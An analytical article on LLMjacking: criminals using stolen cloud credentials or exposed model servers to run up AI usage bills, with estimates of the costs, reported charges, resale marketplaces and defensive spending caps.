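A simple average of the two prices is correct only if half the tokens are input and half are output. Output costs three times as much as input, so the mix makes a large difference:

| Input share of tokens | Average price per 1,000 tokens | Daily cost in four regions |
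|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.008 | $23,040 |
| 90% | $0.0096 | $27,648 |
| 50% | $0.016 | $46,080 |
| 0% | $0.024 | $69,120 |

The first and last rows are limits that no real use would reach, because every request involves both input and output. Role-play, the main use investigators recorded in 2024, is probably close to the second row. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the chat program resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and the input soon exceeds the output.

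The number of regions is also uncertain. Brucato lists seven that supported Bedrock but multiplies by four without explaining why. Using all seven would give $80,640. However, one of them is AWS GovCloud, which is for US government and other regulated work and needs a separate account. Brucato also notes that the available models varied by region, so four may be the number that offered Claude 2.

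AWS re:Post gives a lower quota of 200,000 tokens a minute, which would cut the estimate to $18,432. If nine-tenths of those tokens were input, the estimate would fall further, to about $11,000.

Some customers couldn't use their full quota. In *Amazon Bedrock Claude 3 Opus*, a discussion on AWS re:Post, AWS explained that customers without reserved capacity share a common pool, and that it may slow them below their expected rates when demand is high. One customer reported a limit of one request a minute on two accounts, against a published quota of 50, and an attacker using stolen credentials for such an account would have faced the same limit.

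The sum also leaves out the harm to an owner who is locked out when a thief uses up the quota. A customer service program built on Claude could stop answering, for example. The owner can switch to another model or region, but in the worst case the thief is already using several regions. If the account has a small quota, a thief needs few requests to cause this harm, and the bill would stay low.

### The $100,000 estimate

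In September 2024, Sysdig raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus, without showing the calculation. Opus cost $0.015 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.075 per 1,000 output tokens, an average of $0.045. Applying that average to Brucato's quota in four regions gives $129,600 a day, 2.8 times the original estimate. This fits Sysdig's description of a "nearly three-fold" increase, so Sysdig seems to have changed only the price.

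The same quota probably didn't apply. AWS's current default for Claude 3 Opus in its Virginia region is 400,000 tokens and 50 requests a minute. At that rate, four regions would still cost just over $100,000 a day ($103,680), but three would cost $77,760. Sysdig doesn't list the regions where Opus was available. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, four regions would cost about $48,000 a day.

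The limit on requests matters more for Opus than the limit on tokens. At 50 requests a minute, a thief would have to average 8,000 tokens per request to use the whole token quota. A thief who sent 1,000-token prompts at that rate and got 300-token answers would cost the account owner $2,700 a day in each region, or $10,800 across four regions.

Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) gives a better guide to how much thieves use Opus. It includes a snapshot of the usage counters on a reverse proxy used to sell access. In about four and a half days, the proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens, using at least 36 keys for several companies' models. Opus on AWS accounted for 866 million of the tokens.

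The proxy's software calculated a total of $21,868 by pricing every token as input. Sysdig recalculated it with average prices and got $49,596, of which Opus made up $38,952. The two methods give a cost for Opus of between $2,800 and $8,500 a day to the owners of the keys. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end if most of the prompts were role-play. Even the higher estimate for this busy commercial service is less than a tenth of the $100,000 worst case.

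An appendix to the same report lists monthly costs of using various companies' models around the clock, from $7,101 for DeepSeek to $12.96 million for IBM Watson. Sysdig got these numbers by asking ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence.

### From estimates to bills

Sysdig's publications gradually began to present its estimates as actual losses. Sysdig's *2024 Global Threat Year-in-Review* (2024) states that LLMjacking "originally cost victims up to $46,000 per day". It also describes a July burst of 80,000 calls in three hours, which it equates to a bill of $24,000 to $30,000, or 30 to 38 cents a call. The September report had counted 61,000 calls in its three-hour burst, which would cost $18,000 to $23,000 at the same rate. In a press release, Sysdig (2024) then used the top of the *Year-in-Review* range, writing that the attack had left one victim "on the hook for $30,000". Sysdig has not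 published an invoice for any of these amounts.

AWS charged Permiso $3,500 for the two days in August 2024 when a role-play service used a key Permiso had leaked on purpose, according to Krebs on Security. Most of this was for 75,000 calls to models, which cost less than 5 cents each on average. The bill came to about $1,750 a day, or 4 percent of Brucato's worst case.

The choice of model could explain much of the difference between Permiso's cost per call and Sysdig's. Permiso most often saw attackers use Claude 3 Sonnet, which cost a fifth as much per token as Opus.

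Reports from 2026 describe much larger charges. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), which quotes the Google report, individual incidents ran up over $100,000 in charges in a single day, and totals at some organizations reached $1 million before they cut off the intruders. Actual charges had therefore reached the $100,000 a day that Sysdig calculated in 2024, though on newer models and across several providers.

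*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes an intruder who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. If those calls account for the whole bill, they averaged about $2 each, some 40 times what Permiso paid per call. But Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, mentions the calls and the $1 million separately, without stating that one produced the other. If other calls contributed to the bill, the average was lower.

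| Case | Calls | Cost | Cost per call | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso, August 2024 | 75,000 | $3,500 | Under 5 cents | Bill |
| Sysdig, July 2024 burst | 80,000 | $24,000–$30,000 | 30–38 cents | Estimate |
| Sysdig, proxy reported in 2025 | 132,651 | $21,868–$49,596 | 16–37 cents | Estimate from usage counters |
| Google, reported in 2026 | Over 500,000 | Nearly $1 million | At most about $2 | Charges; may include other calls |

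Longer requests and more expensive models could explain a high cost per call. At the average price of Claude 3 Opus, $2 buys about 44,000 tokens. The proxy in Sysdig's snapshot averaged nearly 17,000 tokens per prompt, and a coding agent that sends large parts of a codebase with every request can use far more.

Larger quotas let the total grow faster. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) announced that AWS had raised the default in its GovCloud regions to 5 million tokens and 1,000 requests a minute, matching its commercial regions. The new token quota is ten times the one Brucato used. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, AWS sets a default quota of 30 million tokens a minute and no limit on the number of requests.

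Companies usually call in Mandiant after something has gone badly wrong, so its cases probably include more large losses than a random sample would. Permiso's bill might have been much higher if AWS hadn't stopped the abuse after about 35 hours.

### Limiting the bill

An owner who checks the bill once a day may notice the abuse too late. In a May 2026 case described by the security company CrowdStrike, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026). The service, whether Bedrock or a similar one, may have rejected many of them for exceeding the quota, so the request count alone is a poor guide to the cost.

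Sugue reports that Google recommends spending caps and separate quotas for each model. These limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft, whereas a billing alarm only helps if someone acts on it. Google also advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation of a language model service as a critical incident. In several of its cases, the intruder turned on a service the victim had never used, so a company without any AI projects can still get a large bill.

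Some intruders also check how much the abuse is costing. One did so on the provider's billing page while creating and deleting a series of short-lived accounts in the victim's cloud environment.

### Access for $30 or $60 a month

In May 2024 Sysdig had only inferred from the intruders' tools that access was being resold. By February 2025 it had found an online storefront selling 30 days of access to the proxy in the snapshot for $30. The proxy's counters showed 18 people using it when the snapshot was taken.

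The seller probably earned a tiny fraction of what the stolen keys' use cost their owners. Sysdig's 2024 review puts one user at 500 to 1,000 calls a day or more. At the proxy's average cost per call, 500 calls would cost the victims $80 to $190, while the seller earned a dollar a day from that customer. At 500 to 1,000 calls a day each, 29 to 58 customers could have produced all the proxy's traffic. They would have paid $870 to $1,740 a month for use that cost the victims at least $140,000.

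The number of customers is unknown. If the average customer made only 50 calls a day, there would have been about 580 of them, paying a total of $17,400 a month. That is still less than an eighth of the lowest estimate of the victims' loss.

Google found a similar business on a larger scale. It calls services that pool stolen keys and resell access through a shared gateway "LLM mixers." According to Tredger, one offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google linked this service to the intruder who cost a victim nearly $1 million. At $60 a month, the service would need to sell more than 16,000 months of access to earn that much.

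A seller pays nothing for the tokens and can buy stolen credentials cheaply. In its 2024 review, Sysdig found some on sale for $20 each, possibly stolen by a group it calls CRYSTALRAY, but didn't say whether they gave access to language models. Google also sees thieves specializing, with some breaking into accounts and others running the services that sell access.

A flat monthly price encourages heavy use because customers save nothing by keeping their prompts short or choosing a cheaper model. The seller has little reason to limit them as long as it can replace the keys that owners shut off.

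### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

On 28 January 2026, the security company Pillar Security published *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), which describes a marketplace that sells access at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. The marketplace presents itself as a single gateway to models from more than 30 providers, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

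If the seller charged for metered use at a discount, it would receive $40 to $60 for every $100 of use at the normal price, a much larger share than it gets from a flat subscription. Cohen and Fogel don't report the marketplace's sales, so its income is unknown.

The operation also differs from the Sysdig case, in which attackers stole AWS keys. Its scanners looked for companies' self-hosted language model servers that anyone on the internet could access. Machines tied to the marketplace tested these servers, usually two to eight hours after the scan. The owner of such a server loses computing power and may have to pay for more, but doesn't get a token bill from Amazon or Anthropic. Pillar counts this as LLMjacking, which stretches the term to cover access gained without a stolen key.

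Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, but this number doesn't measure the size of the marketplace. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. Pillar believes a different group ran that campaign to prepare for deeper break-ins, not to resell access to models.

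Pillar's title calls the operation the first LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace that researchers have attributed to a specific operator. Pillar traced the marketplace to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because the name appeared on the site's administration page. But Sysdig had documented a storefront selling access through stolen keys almost a year earlier. That case is closer to what Brucato suspected in May 2024.
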